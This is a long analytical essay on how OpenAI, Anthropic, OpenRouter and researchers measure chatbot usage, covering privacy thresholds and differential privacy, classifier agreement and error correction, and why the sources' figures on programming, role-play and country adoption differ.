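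Larger samples help rarer topics reach the threshold. Tamkin and colleagues used 2.3 million conversations to compare languages, more than twice as many as for their general figures. They found, for example, that Japanese and Chinese conversations were more likely to be about caring for elderly people. But the results they highlighted were for Spanish, Chinese and Japanese, which all have many speakers. Even in that sample, a topic would need to account for over 4% of Georgian conversations to reach a threshold of 100.

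The developers accept these losses because people tell chatbots things that could hurt them if others found out. Tamkin and colleagues call the privacy measures essential, even though they limit how much detail the system can show. Anthropic also argues that publishing nothing would leave the world "navigating this technological change blind". That is a good reason to publish aggregate figures, but to judge how high the thresholds need to be, we would need to know how much each increase improves privacy.

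### How well do these methods protect users?

Tamkin and colleagues measured how much private information from 5,000 conversations remained after each step. They counted information as private if it could identify a person, a small group or a specific organisation. About 10% of the original conversations contained such information, compared with about 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final cluster descriptions.

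Most of the improvement therefore came from the summaries, before any threshold applied. But the final result of zero doesn't rule out occasional leaks. At 100 conversations per cluster, the size Tamkin and colleagues assume when they estimate costs, 5,000 conversations would make only about 50 clusters. If one cluster in a hundred leaked private information, a test of 50 would find no leaks about 60% of the time. The test also relied on another language model to spot private information, although that model was right on 98% of 1,237 test examples.

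In 2026, Anthropic asked privacy researchers at Imperial College London to look for leaks in the results of its pilot. Anthropic gave the researchers the clusters it planned to publish, a description of the risks it wanted to prevent, and $1,000 in Claude credits, and offered more credits if needed. They had two weeks to identify a user or find another breach, such as a sensitive fact about a small religious congregation or a company's secret plans.

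Anthropic reports that they couldn't identify anyone or find a breach. However, they linked one cluster to a popular open-source software project with high confidence, because the cluster's description contained phrases specific to that tool. Anthropic doesn't count this as a privacy violation, since many unrelated people use the project and the cluster didn't reveal who they were.

Anthropic nevertheless plans to raise its minimum sizes substantially and to make descriptions less likely to repeat distinctive phrases. Both changes will give future researchers less detail. If the minimum rose from a hypothetical 100 to 500, a sample of 250,000 conversations could show only uses that make up at least one in 500, instead of one in 2,500. Rewriting the descriptions alone might have solved this problem with less loss of detail, because the clue was in the wording.

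Thresholds don't always keep a small number secret. Suppose Anthropic reports that users showed low frustration in 70% of a cluster's 100 conversations and medium frustration in 29%, but withholds the count for high frustration because it is too small. If those are the only three categories, readers can work out that one conversation showed high frustration. Statistical agencies often prevent this by withholding a second category as well, which hides more data. Anthropic considers such a deduction harmful only if it reveals something about an identifiable person or group.

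The Imperial audit is useful evidence, but it covered one release, lasted only two weeks, and assumed an outsider who works only from published material. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a local copy of the system on invented medical conversations and found that it could still leak sensitive details about a targeted user despite its layers of protection, though much less often in large samples. They argue that the Imperial audit doesn't rule out such leaks, and that audits are more informative when they assume a more capable adversary. Anthropic thinks the scenario they tested is possible but very impractical.

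### What would a mathematical guarantee cost?

The dispute is hard to settle because Anthropic's protections depend on how well a language model follows instructions. Differential privacy guarantees a limit on how much any one conversation can affect the published results, regardless of how well a model follows instructions.

Suppose x and x′ are two datasets that are identical except that one contains an extra conversation. A method M satisfies differential privacy if, for any set E of possible results,

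Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

where δ is normally tiny. With ε = 1, adding or removing one conversation can make a result at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from δ. A smaller ε gives stronger protection. Researchers usually achieve it by adding random noise.

Tamkin and colleagues thought such a guarantee would be difficult to provide for a system that produces detailed written descriptions. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) provided one in *URANIA* by restricting what the descriptions can draw on. Their system, Urania, also summarises conversations and groups them with k-means, but it adds noise when choosing the cluster centres. It then adds noise to each cluster's size and skips clusters that appear too small.

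To describe a cluster, a language model chooses up to five keywords from a list of about 200 for each sampled conversation. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts and passes only the most common keywords to another model, which writes the description without seeing any conversation. The privacy guarantee therefore holds even if a model ignores its instructions. But a description can reflect only the words on the list, which is also a weakness of fixed categories.

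Liu and colleagues tested Urania on LMSYS-Chat-1M against a simplified copy of Anthropic's system that had no privacy guarantee. They measured how many of the topics in the copy's descriptions also appeared in Urania's. Each ε in the table is the total for all the steps, including the choice of keywords.

| Privacy setting | Total ε | Topics retained | Clusters | AI evaluators preferring Urania |
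|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | No limit | 91% | Not given | Not given |
| Very low | 17 | 72% | About 3,700 | 62% |
| Low | 14 | 46% | About 3,300 | 65% |
| Medium | 8 | 27% | Not given | 69% |
| High | 5 | 8% | About 300 | 64% |

The design itself loses 9% of the topics, and noise accounts for the rest of the loss. Between the two weakest settings, the number of clusters fell by 11%, but the share of topics retained fell by more than a third. Liu and colleagues suspect that the noisy clustering systematically leaves out certain kinds of conversation, but they couldn't tell which kinds.

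Even the strongest setting, ε = 5, gives a fairly weak guarantee, since one conversation could make a result up to about 148 times as likely. With ε = 17, the limit is about 24 million times, which is almost no guarantee. These are worst-case limits, and the actual leakage may be far smaller. A researcher would still lose 28% of the topics at ε = 17 and 92% at ε = 5.

The language-model evaluator's preferences seem to contradict this. Across all the versions that Liu and colleagues tested, it picked Urania's descriptions over the other system's 62% to 70% of the time. But when it scored each description separately from 1 to 5, both systems averaged below 1.4. The evaluator was mostly choosing between two bad descriptions, and may have picked Urania's because broad descriptions sound more comprehensive.

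Such a preference can overlook missing details. In one example, a user asked whether the chatbot spoke Russian. The system without a privacy guarantee put the conversation under "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania put it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". Liu and colleagues explain that a word like "Russian" may not be on the keyword list. A researcher studying Russian speakers could not find that conversation.

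The researchers also tested whether Urania leaks less than the other system in practice. They made up 99 harmless conversations and one sensitive medical one, then ran each system 200 times, including the sensitive conversation in half of the runs. They used a simple detector to predict from the descriptions whether a run had included that conversation. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the detector scored 0.53 for Urania and 0.58 for the other system.

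With 200 runs, chance typically moves such a score by about 0.04, so the difference between the two could easily be luck. Urania's total ε in this test was 21, an even weaker guarantee than in the table. The test doesn't show much practical benefit from the guarantee, but Liu and colleagues point out that they didn't design it as a serious attack.

Urania probably loses accuracy mostly when finding and describing clusters, because counting conversations needs little noise. With ε = 1, the noise Urania adds to a cluster's size typically changes it by only one or two conversations. If each conversation had one label from a fixed list, as in OpenAI's topic figures, a company could publish a count of 250 with the same protection and lose almost no accuracy.

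But this protects single conversations, and people usually have many. If one person could contribute up to 20, protecting all of them equally well would require about 20 times as much noise, which would typically shift a count by 28 conversations in either direction. That would barely affect a count of 25,000, but it is more than the 25 conversations in the earlier example. Liu and colleagues leave protecting all of a user's conversations together to future work.

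## How accurate are the automatic labels?

A company knows how much noise it adds to protect privacy, but it can learn how often its classifiers are wrong only if someone reads a sample of conversations and labels them by hand. Both companies have arranged their research so that almost nobody does this.

Even a careful reader can't always be sure of the right label. For example, whether a message is part of someone's job depends on what the sender had in mind, and Chatterji and colleagues acknowledge that they "never directly observe the ground truth". They treat their labels as the best guesses a human reader would make, so they judge a classifier by how well its labels match those people give.

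### How closely do classifiers agree with people?

Chatterji and colleagues tested their classifiers against human labels for conversations from WildChat. *What the Methodology Really Tells Us*, a critical post on the blog Thoughtful Technologist, gives the size of the test set as 149 conversations. The usual measure of agreement in such tests is Cohen's kappa,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the share of conversations on which two raters agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each label. Suppose two people each label 30 of 100 messages as work. If they chose at random, they would agree on about 58 messages (9 as work and 49 as other). If they actually agree on 79, kappa is (0.79 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

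According to the blog post, kappa between OpenAI's human annotators was 0.46 for conversation topics. The annotators often disagreed about a conversation's topic, so if one topic appears slightly more common than another, the difference may depend on how the classifier separates the two.

The interaction-quality classifier looks for signs of satisfaction in the user's next message and labels the exchange good, bad or unknown. Chatterji and colleagues report that good interactions were more than four times as common as bad ones by July 2025, but human annotators barely agreed on which were which, with a kappa of only 0.13. OpenAI also keeps the classifier's prompt secret, so outsiders can't test it. The researchers did compare its labels with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, which is useful because those ratings come from the traffic they were studying.

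A low kappa can exaggerate disagreement when nearly all cases belong to one category. In *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026), two groups of people gave identical scores 97% of the time on one measure, but kappa was −0.01 because almost every conversation received the top score. A similar imbalance may have lowered OpenAI's kappa of 0.13. But people and models can label satisfaction fairly consistently. In *WildFeedback* (2024), kappa for satisfaction was 0.70 between people and 0.69 between people and a GPT model.

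The label for work seems much more reliable. *How People Use ChatGPT: Conversation-Level Evidence from India, Nigeria, Brazil, and Pakistan* (2026), a separate study, used a model to sort conversations into work, coursework and personal use. One of its researchers labelled about 50 conversations from each country without seeing the model's labels. The model's labels matched 88% of the researcher's, and kappa was 0.82. This supports OpenAI's figures only indirectly, because OpenAI's classifier has only two categories and uses a different prompt.

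The same study found a serious problem with another OpenAI classification, which divides messages into Asking (seeking information or advice), Doing (requesting a piece of work, such as an email or code) and Expressing (neither). The study's classifier found 78% of the conversations that the researcher had labelled Expressing, but only 35% of those it put in that category belonged there. OpenAI puts Expressing at 11% of ChatGPT messages. If OpenAI's classifier makes similar errors, the true figure could be much lower.

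The February 2026 edition of Signals used the same prompts as the 2025 study, so these doubts also apply to newer data. OpenAI tells readers to treat the labels as "inferred behavioral categories", not as self-reports by users.

### What has Anthropic tested?

Anthropic's best-known accuracy figure comes from conversations that Claude wrote. Tamkin and colleagues chose 20 broad topics, such as financial planning, and had Claude divide them into narrower ones and write 19,476 conversations in 15 languages. Their system summarised and clustered the conversations, then assigned each cluster to one of the 20 topics. It put 94% of the conversations under the right topic, while guessing would have put 5% there. Accuracy ranged from 93% in Georgian to 95% in English.

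This was a fairly easy test. Claude wrote each conversation to fit one topic, whereas real users change the subject. The system also had the list of correct topics when it made the final assignment, and a conversation put in the wrong cluster still counted as correct if that cluster belonged to the right broad topic. In a second test with 18 harmful topics, accuracy fell to 84%. Tamkin and colleagues attribute this partly to overlap between the topics and partly to Claude's evasiveness, which probably also made the invented conversations worse.

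They also had people read 200 real conversations, half of them random and half flagged as potentially harmful. Claude had summarised 93% of the random ones accurately, though with only 100 conversations the true rate could plausibly be from 86% to 97%. Most errors occurred in long conversations on several topics, where Claude sometimes left out requests and tended to keep the more harmful ones. In a separate check of 5,904 cluster assignments, on average 3% of the conversations in a cluster didn't clearly belong there.

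These checks of summaries and clusters covered only conversation topics. Anthropic warns that the 2024 paper didn't validate Claude's judgements of users' emotions or a model's behaviour, and that nobody should cite its accuracy figures to support results based on those judgements. Claude can recognise a conversation about tax, but it might still misjudge whether a user is frustrated or a model is flattering them.

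Anthropic's *Appendix to "How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship"* (2025) compares Claude's labels with those of three people on 100 conversations that users had agreed to share, for example by sending feedback or reporting a bug. Claude's labels agreed with theirs 84.3% of the time on the type of emotional conversation, such as coaching or companionship, 89.8% on whether Claude had pushed back against the user, and 93.9% on whether the user mainly wanted content written.

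The figure for pushback is hard to interpret because Anthropic reports simple agreement without kappa. If Claude had pushed back in 10% of the conversations, a classifier that always answered "no" would have been right 90% of the time. People who send feedback may also have had unusually good or bad conversations.

Anthropic also tested its labels for emotional tone on standard collections of text. Claude correctly classified 92.4% of film reviews as positive or negative, but only 67.6% of tweets as positive, negative or neutral. The best published system scored 73.4% on the tweets, so the task is hard for any model. But neither reviews nor tweets closely resemble a conversation in which Claude has to guess someone's mood from how they ask for help.

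The January 2026 edition of the Economic Index introduced nine new classifiers, including ones that estimate how long a task would take a person and whether Claude completed it. Anthropic compared the labels with a human researcher's on a small set of Claude.ai conversations from users who had given feedback. For the API, it used internal and synthetic data. Anthropic mainly tested for "directional accuracy", and the edition gives no agreement rates for individual classifiers.

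A measure with directional accuracy can rank things correctly even if its numbers are off. For example, Claude estimated that the software requests in one cluster would take a professional an average of 3.3 hours without AI, compared with 1.8 hours for requests about managing everyday life. If every estimate were twice the true time, the software requests would still rank as longer.

### Do results on WildChat carry over to private traffic?

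Both companies have used WildChat to test their labels because it is public. However, *How people use ChatGPT* compared WildChat with a broader sample and found that it overstated programming by a factor of four to seven. A classifier that does well on WildChat has therefore been tested on plenty of code, but perhaps on few examples of what other people ask about.

Agreement between a classifier and human labellers can change a great deal with the mix of conversations, even if the classifier and the human labels stay the same. Hicke and Tomlinson used GPT-4o-mini to classify whether the chatbot had completed the user's task in WildChat-4.8M. To check its labels, they labelled 300 conversations themselves, drawn equally from those the model had labelled completed, partially completed and not completed. One of them agreed with the model 52% of the time and the other 39%. When they reweighted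 the results to match the actual mix in WildChat, the figures rose to 72% and 81%. They rose because one common label, on which people agreed with the model more often, now counted for more.

In Anthropic's 2026 pilot, questions that had worked on WildChat gave misleading results on Claude conversations. Anthropic's staff spend weeks refining a question before they rely on the answers. Anthropic says the outside groups in the pilot couldn't do this with Claude conversations because each new set of results would have needed another privacy review.

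WildChat's casual and creative conversations probably made some questions look easier than they were. Someone writing a story with a chatbot often says what they like or hate about the latest draft, which gives Claude evidence for a facet about the user's feelings, while someone who pastes in a spreadsheet formula and asks for a correction gives almost no clue about how they feel.

Anthropic withdrew one facet from the Oxford group's results because it strongly suspected that a badly phrased question had produced misleading cluster descriptions. Presumably the descriptions looked wrong to the staff who reviewed them. A less obvious mistake could easily have gone unnoticed, because only someone able to compare a plausible description with the conversations could tell that it was wrong.

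### Forced answers and exaggerated descriptions

Some of these errors arise because Claude answers a question even when the conversation gives no basis for an answer. Anthropic gives the example of a facet that records each user's attitude towards running. If a user only wants book recommendations, Claude might conclude that they dislike running because they prefer to sit still. Without a "not applicable" option, Claude assigns every conversation an attitude to running, and the published shares add up to 100% even if hardly anyone mentioned running.

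The same happens when the facet is a question about what Claude did wrong in each conversation. Claude will find some fault, however small, in every one, so the clusters can't show how often something really went wrong. Anthropic recommends including a "nothing notable" option, or first selecting the relevant conversations with a separate classifier.

Cluster descriptions can make small faults sound serious. Clusters that clearly describe harmful behaviour are "slightly preferred" in the prompt for writing the descriptions, and Claude tends to name a problem when asked to look for one. Anthropic says that ordinary legal guidance may be described as "uncredentialed legal advice", and a correct answer given without hedging as "overconfidence". This bias is useful to a safety team, which would rather check a false alarm than miss a real problem. But a reader who takes the descriptions literally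 would think that Claude misbehaves far more than it does.

Labeling errors can also make two things look related when they aren't. The Oxford group's early results suggest that users are more positive in conversations where Claude is warm. But Claude rates both its warmth and the user's mood from the same text. If a friendly phrase from Claude makes the whole exchange seem pleasant, Claude may also rate the user as happier, and the two labels will rise together even if users feel no different. The relationship may well be real, but testing it would require a separate measure of how users felt, such as asking them.

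A second run on the same conversations produces different clusters because several steps involve randomness. In its 2025 study of emotional conversations, Anthropic set Claude to vary its wording slightly when summarising and much more when naming clusters. Claude might therefore summarise the same conversation as "asked for help with a cover letter" in one run and "wanted to apply for a marketing job" in another, which could group it with different conversations. The clustering algorithm can also produce different groups depending on which provisional centres it starts from.

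These small differences matter because conversations rarely form separate groups, and Tamkin and colleagues describe them as a continuous range. Many conversations fall between cover letters, career advice and complaints about a boss and could reasonably be put in more than one of these categories, so a slight shift in a boundary changes how those near it are labeled. Fixed categories stop the boundaries from moving between runs, but the classifier can still put conversations in the wrong one.

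### Why are rare categories the hardest to measure?

Even a very accurate classifier can greatly overstate a rare use. Its sensitivity is the share of true cases that it finds, and its specificity is the share of other cases that it correctly leaves out. Suppose 0.4% of conversations are role-play, and a classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. In 100,000 conversations, it would produce these results:

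| | Conversations | Labelled role-play |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 400 | 360 |
| Other | 99,600 | 996 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,356 |

The company would report a share of 1.36%, more than three times the true share, and 73% of the conversations labelled role-play would be something else. The overestimate comes from the 1% error rate on the other conversations, because they far outnumber the role-play ones. Missing 10% of the real cases has little effect on the reported share.

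In general, if p is the true share, the reported share q is

q = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)

where Se is sensitivity and Sp is specificity. Solving for p gives a correction:

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

In the example, (0.01356 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.004, which is the true 0.4%. But this works only if the two error rates are right for the conversations being labeled. If a company measured a specificity of 99% on WildChat and applied it to private traffic, where the true specificity was slightly different, the result would be wrong.

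| True specificity in private traffic | Reported share | Share after the WildChat correction |
|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 0.86% | −0.16% |
| 99% | 1.36% | 0.40% |
| 98% | 2.35% | 1.52% |

If the classifier does half a point better on private traffic than on WildChat, the correction gives a negative share, which is impossible. If it does one point worse, the corrected share is almost four times the true one. Its accuracy could easily differ by that much between WildChat, where many users write stories, and a commercial chatbot.

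Reading the flagged conversations in WildChat wouldn't reveal the problem either. If 10% of WildChat conversations were role-play, 91% of the conversations flagged by the same classifier would actually be role-play, but in traffic with 0.4% role-play, only 27% of the flagged conversations would be.

Chatterji and colleagues report that 0.4% of ChatGPT messages were in their category for games and role-play. Their classifier must have done better than the one in the example, since it put only 0.4% of messages in this category, rightly or wrongly. But the true share could still be 0.2% if half of those labels were wrong and few cases were missed, or 0.8% if all the labels were right but the classifier missed half of the real cases. A test on 149 conversations can't narrow this down, because even if it found no false positives, the false-positive rate could be as high as 2%, five times the reported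 share.

The classifier in the four-country study put over twice as many conversations in the Expressing category as belonged there (0.78 / 0.35 ≈ 2.2), and the study treats its own figure for Expressing as a noisy upper limit. The same ratio can't reliably correct OpenAI's 11% for Expressing, because the study labelled whole conversations from four countries, while OpenAI labelled single messages from around the world. Dividing 11% by 2.2 gives about 5%, which only indicates how large the error might be.

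Large categories and trends are much more reliable. If the error rates stay the same, misclassification makes a change look smaller than it is, because the reported change equals the true change multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1). If both were 90%, the reported 20-point fall in ChatGPT's work share, from 47% to 27%, would correspond to a true fall of 25 points.

*What the Methodology Really Tells Us* suggests that the growth of non-work use may come from biases in classification. It illustrates one such bias with an invented conversation about work that ends in a casual remark, which the prompt labelled "not work". But a constant bias can't create a 20-point fall in the share of work messages. In the example with 90% accuracy, the classifier would have to recognise 90% of work messages in 2024 but only 47% in 2025. Messages may have become somewhat harder to classify, but probably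 not by that much.

### Can Claude judge its own work?

Bias is a more obvious concern when Claude labels whether a task succeeded than when it labels a conversation's topic, because it is grading a Claude model's work for Anthropic, the company that sells it. Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded in 67% of Claude.ai conversations and 49% of API records in November 2025, and it uses these rates to adjust its estimates of which jobs are exposed to AI.

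Under the correction formula, a reported success rate of 67% can correspond to very different true rates, depending on how accurately Claude judges its own work. If Claude recognises 95% of its successes but also passes 40% of its failures, the true rate is 49%. If it is stricter, recognising only 80% of its successes and passing 5% of its failures, the true rate is 83%. These error rates are invented, but Anthropic hasn't published real ones that would rule them out.

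The limited evidence doesn't clearly point towards leniency. In guidance to its pilot partners, Anthropic says that Claude tends to find fault, including with its own replies, though this applies to questions that ask about problems. When the company tested ways to measure success, a simple question matched one researcher's ratings of a few conversations better than a detailed question did. That suggests the company made a real effort to find a good measure, but the comparison was too small to estimate a bias.

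Even people with no stake in the answer find it hard to judge whether a task succeeded. When Hicke and Tomlinson labelled whether tasks in WildChat were completed, they agreed on only 62% of conversations, with a kappa of 0.25. They concluded that the model's labels mostly reflected how concrete the task was, since a conversation consisting only of "Hi" has nothing to complete. If the same is true of Claude's labels, its success rates for different kinds of task partly measure how clearly people defined what they wanted.

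Some of the 18-point gap between chat and the API may arise because the judge sees only a single exchange in each API record. A reply that leaves a program half fixed may look like a failure even if the next one completes the repair. Anthropic suggests that people get better results in chat because they can clarify and correct, which is also plausible.

Estimates of time have stronger support because they can be checked against data from outside the conversation. METR, the evaluation group in the 2026 pilot, compared Claude's estimates of how long coding tasks would take without AI to the times developers had needed in an earlier study. Anthropic reports that the two were correlated. This supports comparisons between short and long tasks, but the correlation would be just as high if Claude doubled every estimate, which would also double the calculated speedup from using Claude.

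## Why do the sources give different pictures of chatbot use?

The sources differ most visibly on programming. Chatterji and colleagues classified 4.2% of ChatGPT messages as computer programming and compared this with 33% of work-related Claude conversations in the first edition of the Anthropic Economic Index. By these figures, programming is about eight times as common on Claude. People probably use Claude for programming much more, but the two companies also counted different things.

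The table gives the closest figures from each source. Dashes mark cells with no directly comparable figure.

| Source and date | Unit | Programming | Writing | Work | Personal or emotional | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatterji and colleagues, ChatGPT, May 2024 to June 2025 | One message per conversation | 4.2% | 24% in mid-2025 | 27% in June 2025 | 1.9%, relationships and reflection | 0.4%, with games |
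| OpenAI, Signals, September 2026 | Messages | Only within Technical Help | No longer the largest topic | 32.2% | Only within Self-Expression | Only within Self-Expression |
| Anthropic, Claude chat, November 2025 | Conversations | 15% by request; 34% or 36% by occupation | – | 46% | 35%, all personal use | – |
| Anthropic, Claude chat and Cowork, spring 2026 | Conversations | About 17%, by output | About 33%, by output | – | 35% on weekdays, almost 50% at weekends, all personal use | – |
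| WildChat, before September 2024 | Conversations | 13% to 15% | 18% to 23% | – | – | 34% for all fiction (English, WildChat-1M) |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M, April to August 2023 | English prompts | Most of a sample, with coding and software combined | – | – | – | – |

Signals is the newest source on ChatGPT, but its topics are too broad for updating the most quoted numbers. The data dictionary that OpenAI published with the first release lists only seven topics, which group programming with calculations and data analysis, and role-play with greetings and personal reflection.

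### One conversation under three sets of labels

Suppose a café owner sends a chatbot three messages in one conversation. She asks for a Python script that adds up her sales by weekday. Then she pastes in a letter to the café's landlord and asks for a shorter version. Finally, she writes that she is worried and can't sleep. Under the published definitions, she would probably receive these labels:

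| Scheme | What gets a label | Probable label |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's topics | The sampled message | Computer programming, editing, or relationships and personal reflection |
| O*NET tasks, as Anthropic uses them | The whole conversation | A software task |
| Anthropic's use categories | The whole conversation | Work |

The 2025 ChatGPT study sampled one message per conversation, so a thousand conversations like this one would add about 333 messages to each of the three topics. In Anthropic's figures, all thousand would count both as software and as work.

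Only about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics, so second topics can't explain a gap of almost 30 percentage points.

The O*NET label is also uncertain. Cai, YeckehZaare and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where can AI be used?* that many O*NET tasks combine several activities, which makes it hard to tell which part applies. The café owner's script would fit calculating financial data, one of the broader O*NET work activities in OpenAI's list, about as well as it would fit a programming activity.

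The definitions matter even more for emotional topics. OpenAI instructed its classifier to put "Im feeling worried" under relationships and personal reflection, a request for tips on reducing stress under health and self-care, and "I want you to be my AI girlfriend" under games and role-play. Someone studying emotional use would need parts of all three categories, so the 1.9% is probably too low for that purpose.

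Even a broader definition wouldn't make emotional support the most common use. Practical guidance, writing and information-seeking together make up about 77% of ChatGPT use, which leaves little room for another category to lead. Chatterji and colleagues contrast their findings with a 2025 ranking by Zao-Sanders that put therapy and companionship first. Zao-Sanders collected examples from Reddit, Quora and online articles, where people are presumably more likely to describe getting help from a chatbot during a divorce than using one to shorten an email.

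The sources also categorize writing differently. OpenAI's classifier counts a request for presentation slides as multimedia, while Anthropic's June edition groups presentations with documents as written deliverables. Such choices may explain part of the difference between 24% and a third.

OpenAI and Anthropic also define personal use differently. OpenAI's figure of 73% for non-work messages includes homework, which Anthropic counts separately as coursework. The comparable figure for Claude.ai is therefore the 54% of conversations in November 2025 that were personal or coursework, not the 35% that were personal.

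Definitions alone can more than double the share of conversations counted as software work. In Anthropic's January edition, the main software category contained 15% of Claude.ai conversations, while computer and mathematical occupations accounted for at least 34% of the same sample. The June edition also classifies conversations by what Claude produced, and code and technical work made up about a sixth of chat and Cowork conversations. A conversation about why a program crashes may produce an explanation instead of code, in which case it would not count toward that sixth.

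### How much of the programming gap is real?

Chatterji and colleagues give two reasons for the gap between 4.2% and 33%. They think Claude has different users, and they note that Anthropic's first edition included only conversations that might involve an occupational task.

The O*NET results for ChatGPT allow a rough correction for the second reason. The activity group "Working with Computers" accounts for 4.9% of all ChatGPT messages and 10.8% of work-related ones. Anthropic's filter let through some conversations that were not for work (23% of those that passed), so the fairest ChatGPT figure for comparison is probably between those two figures. That would make Claude's 33% between three and seven times as high.

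The gap between Claude and ChatGPT also depends on the date. The 4.2% is an average over 13 months in which technical help fell from 12% to about 5% of ChatGPT use. Programming made up 55% of technical help over the whole period. If that proportion stayed the same, programming fell from about 6.6% of ChatGPT use in July 2024 to 2.8% a year later. Claude's 33% is five times the first figure and twelve times the second.

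Other topics changed just as quickly. Writing fell from 36% to 24% of ChatGPT use between July 2024 and July 2025, measured on the same product with the same classifier. Nobody can estimate the effect of LMSYS-Chat-1M's age this way, because its collection lasted only five months and no later release uses the same site and method.

The rest of the programming gap must come mostly from differences in users and products, which the published data can't fully separate. Comparisons within a single product give an idea of how much differences between users can matter. On Bing Copilot, programming's share was almost four points higher among heavy users than among light ones, measured with the same classifier. Use also varies by job. Writing makes up about 40% of all work-related ChatGPT messages, but 52% of those from people in management and business, according to UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily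 Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. The 12-point difference is approximate because the two figures cover slightly different periods and samples.

To measure the same effect between ChatGPT and Claude, researchers would need to compare users of each who have the same job. Anthropic's survey included many programmers, which suggests that the effect could be large, but its published results are mainly about automation and expectations, not what people in each job ask about.

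Chatbot use can differ between products even when the company and subject are the same. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* reports that, in Anthropic's study of research use, data analysis accounted for 33.7% of Claude sessions but 48.1% of those in Claude Code. At least part of the 14-point gap exists because researchers who write a lot of code are more likely to choose Claude Code.

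The June edition of the Index comes closer to separating the two. Anthropic used a scale from 1 to 5 to rate how much Claude decided for itself, and the average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork. About two thirds of this difference arose because people delegated more in Claude Code for the same kind of request, and one third because they made different kinds of requests. The difference was still 0.26 points among sessions that used the Sonnet model, so the choice of model can't explain all of it.

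New features can also change a product's mix of uses even when its users stay the same. Multimedia grew from 2% to just over 7% of ChatGPT messages in the year to mid-2025, with a spike in April after OpenAI improved image generation. The share had reached 7.8% by the second quarter of 2026, after OpenAI released another image model, according to the company's *From asking to doing* (2026). In Brazil and Colombia, it was more than one message in ten.

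### How OpenRouter's tokens change the ranking

Changing the unit of counting can change a category's share of use more than any of these causes. The median Claude conversation that produces a blog post or article has 13 exchanges in chat or Cowork, but only one human prompt in Claude Code. If researchers counted user messages instead of conversations, a typical blog post from chat would count 13 times as much as one from Claude Code.

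Measuring use in tokens produces still larger differences. In Claude's work-related conversations, building an app takes more than three times the median number of tokens, and a typical explanation takes about a fifth of the median, so one app counts as much as roughly 15 explanations.

OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to more than 300 models from over 60 providers, publishes its usage in tokens. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed over 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter's traffic; they work for the company and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Programming grew from about 11% of tokens in early 2025 to over 50% late in the year. Role-play made up about 52% of the tokens that went through open models, whose weights anyone can download. On ChatGPT, programming and role-play together make up less than 5% of messages.

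The lengths of the requests allow a rough conversion from tokens. If programming has a share T of all tokens, and its requests are L times as long as other requests, then its share of requests is

T / (T + L(1 − T))

Aubakirova and colleagues report that programming prompts are 3 to 4 times as long as general-purpose ones. If programming accounts for 50% of tokens, it would then make up 20% to 25% of requests. If their comparison is instead with the average of all requests, including programming, the share is 50% divided by 3 or 4, or about 13% to 17%.

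Programming's share is therefore at most half the headline figure when measured in requests instead of tokens. It would still be three to six times as common as on ChatGPT, because of OpenRouter's customers, the software they connect to it and the way it classifies requests. The data don't show how much each of these contributes. Aubakirova and colleagues describe the same series as a share of tokens in the text and a share of queries in a caption, which makes the unit easy to confuse. They write that consistent topic labels became available only in May 2025, so the starting figure of 11% may be less reliable than the later ones.

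They don't give a separate length for role-play, but counting tokens probably exaggerates its share as well. Many apps resend the whole earlier conversation with each new message so that the model can follow the story. Suppose a user and a character have 50 exchanges of 200 tokens each. If every request includes everything so far, the service processes 255,000 tokens, compared with 10,000 for 50 unrelated exchanges of the same length.

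The 52% also covers only open models, which handled about a third of all tokens by late 2025. Role-play on open models was therefore about 17% of all tokens. Proprietary models handled 42% of role-play tokens in the latest weeks, so role-play on all models would come to roughly 30%. That is still far above ChatGPT's 0.4%, but OpenRouter's category is much broader and includes adult content and some creative dialogue. Most of the analyses also leave out requests that fit no category, which raises every other share.

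OpenRouter's labels have other weaknesses. An automatic tool classified about 0.25% of requests, all from customers who had agreed to this for a discount. It read at most the first 1,000 characters of each prompt. Many apps put their own instructions there, so the label may describe the app better than it describes what the user wanted. OpenRouter's data are valuable for studying developers who buy access to many models, but these customers differ too much from ordinary chatbot users to represent them, although Aubakirova and colleagues call OpenRouter a "representative lens" on how people use language models.

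### Do the country rankings agree?

The companies' country figures agree better than their topic figures, even though each company measures something different.

| Company | Measure | Population | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude.ai conversations per person | Working age | 5–12 February 2026 |
| OpenAI | Rank by consumer ChatGPT messages per person | Everyone | 2025 |
| Microsoft | Share of people using any of 19 AI tools | Working age | First quarter of 2026 |

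Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *The Jagged Global Economy*, calculated each country's "exposure" to AI from how many people work in each occupation and how much of that occupation's work AI could speed up. Exposure accounted for 77% of the variation between countries in Claude use, 81% in ChatGPT ranks and 61% in Microsoft's adoption rates.

All three companies find more use in countries with more office work and higher incomes. Exposure barely improves predictions of use once white-collar employment and national income are included. The shared pattern may reflect wealth, education or internet access as much as the tasks people do at work.

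Murugan and colleagues compare each company's figures with exposure, not with those of the other companies. But if two measures have correlations r₁ and r₂ with a third, their correlation with each other must be at least

r₁r₂ − √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))

For Anthropic and OpenAI, r₁² is 0.77 and r₂² is 0.81, so the minimum is about 0.58. It is about 0.43 for OpenAI and Microsoft, and 0.39 for Anthropic and Microsoft. These minimums are approximate because the figures don't all cover quite the same countries. The actual agreement is probably closer than these minimums, but individual countries could still rank quite differently from one source to another.

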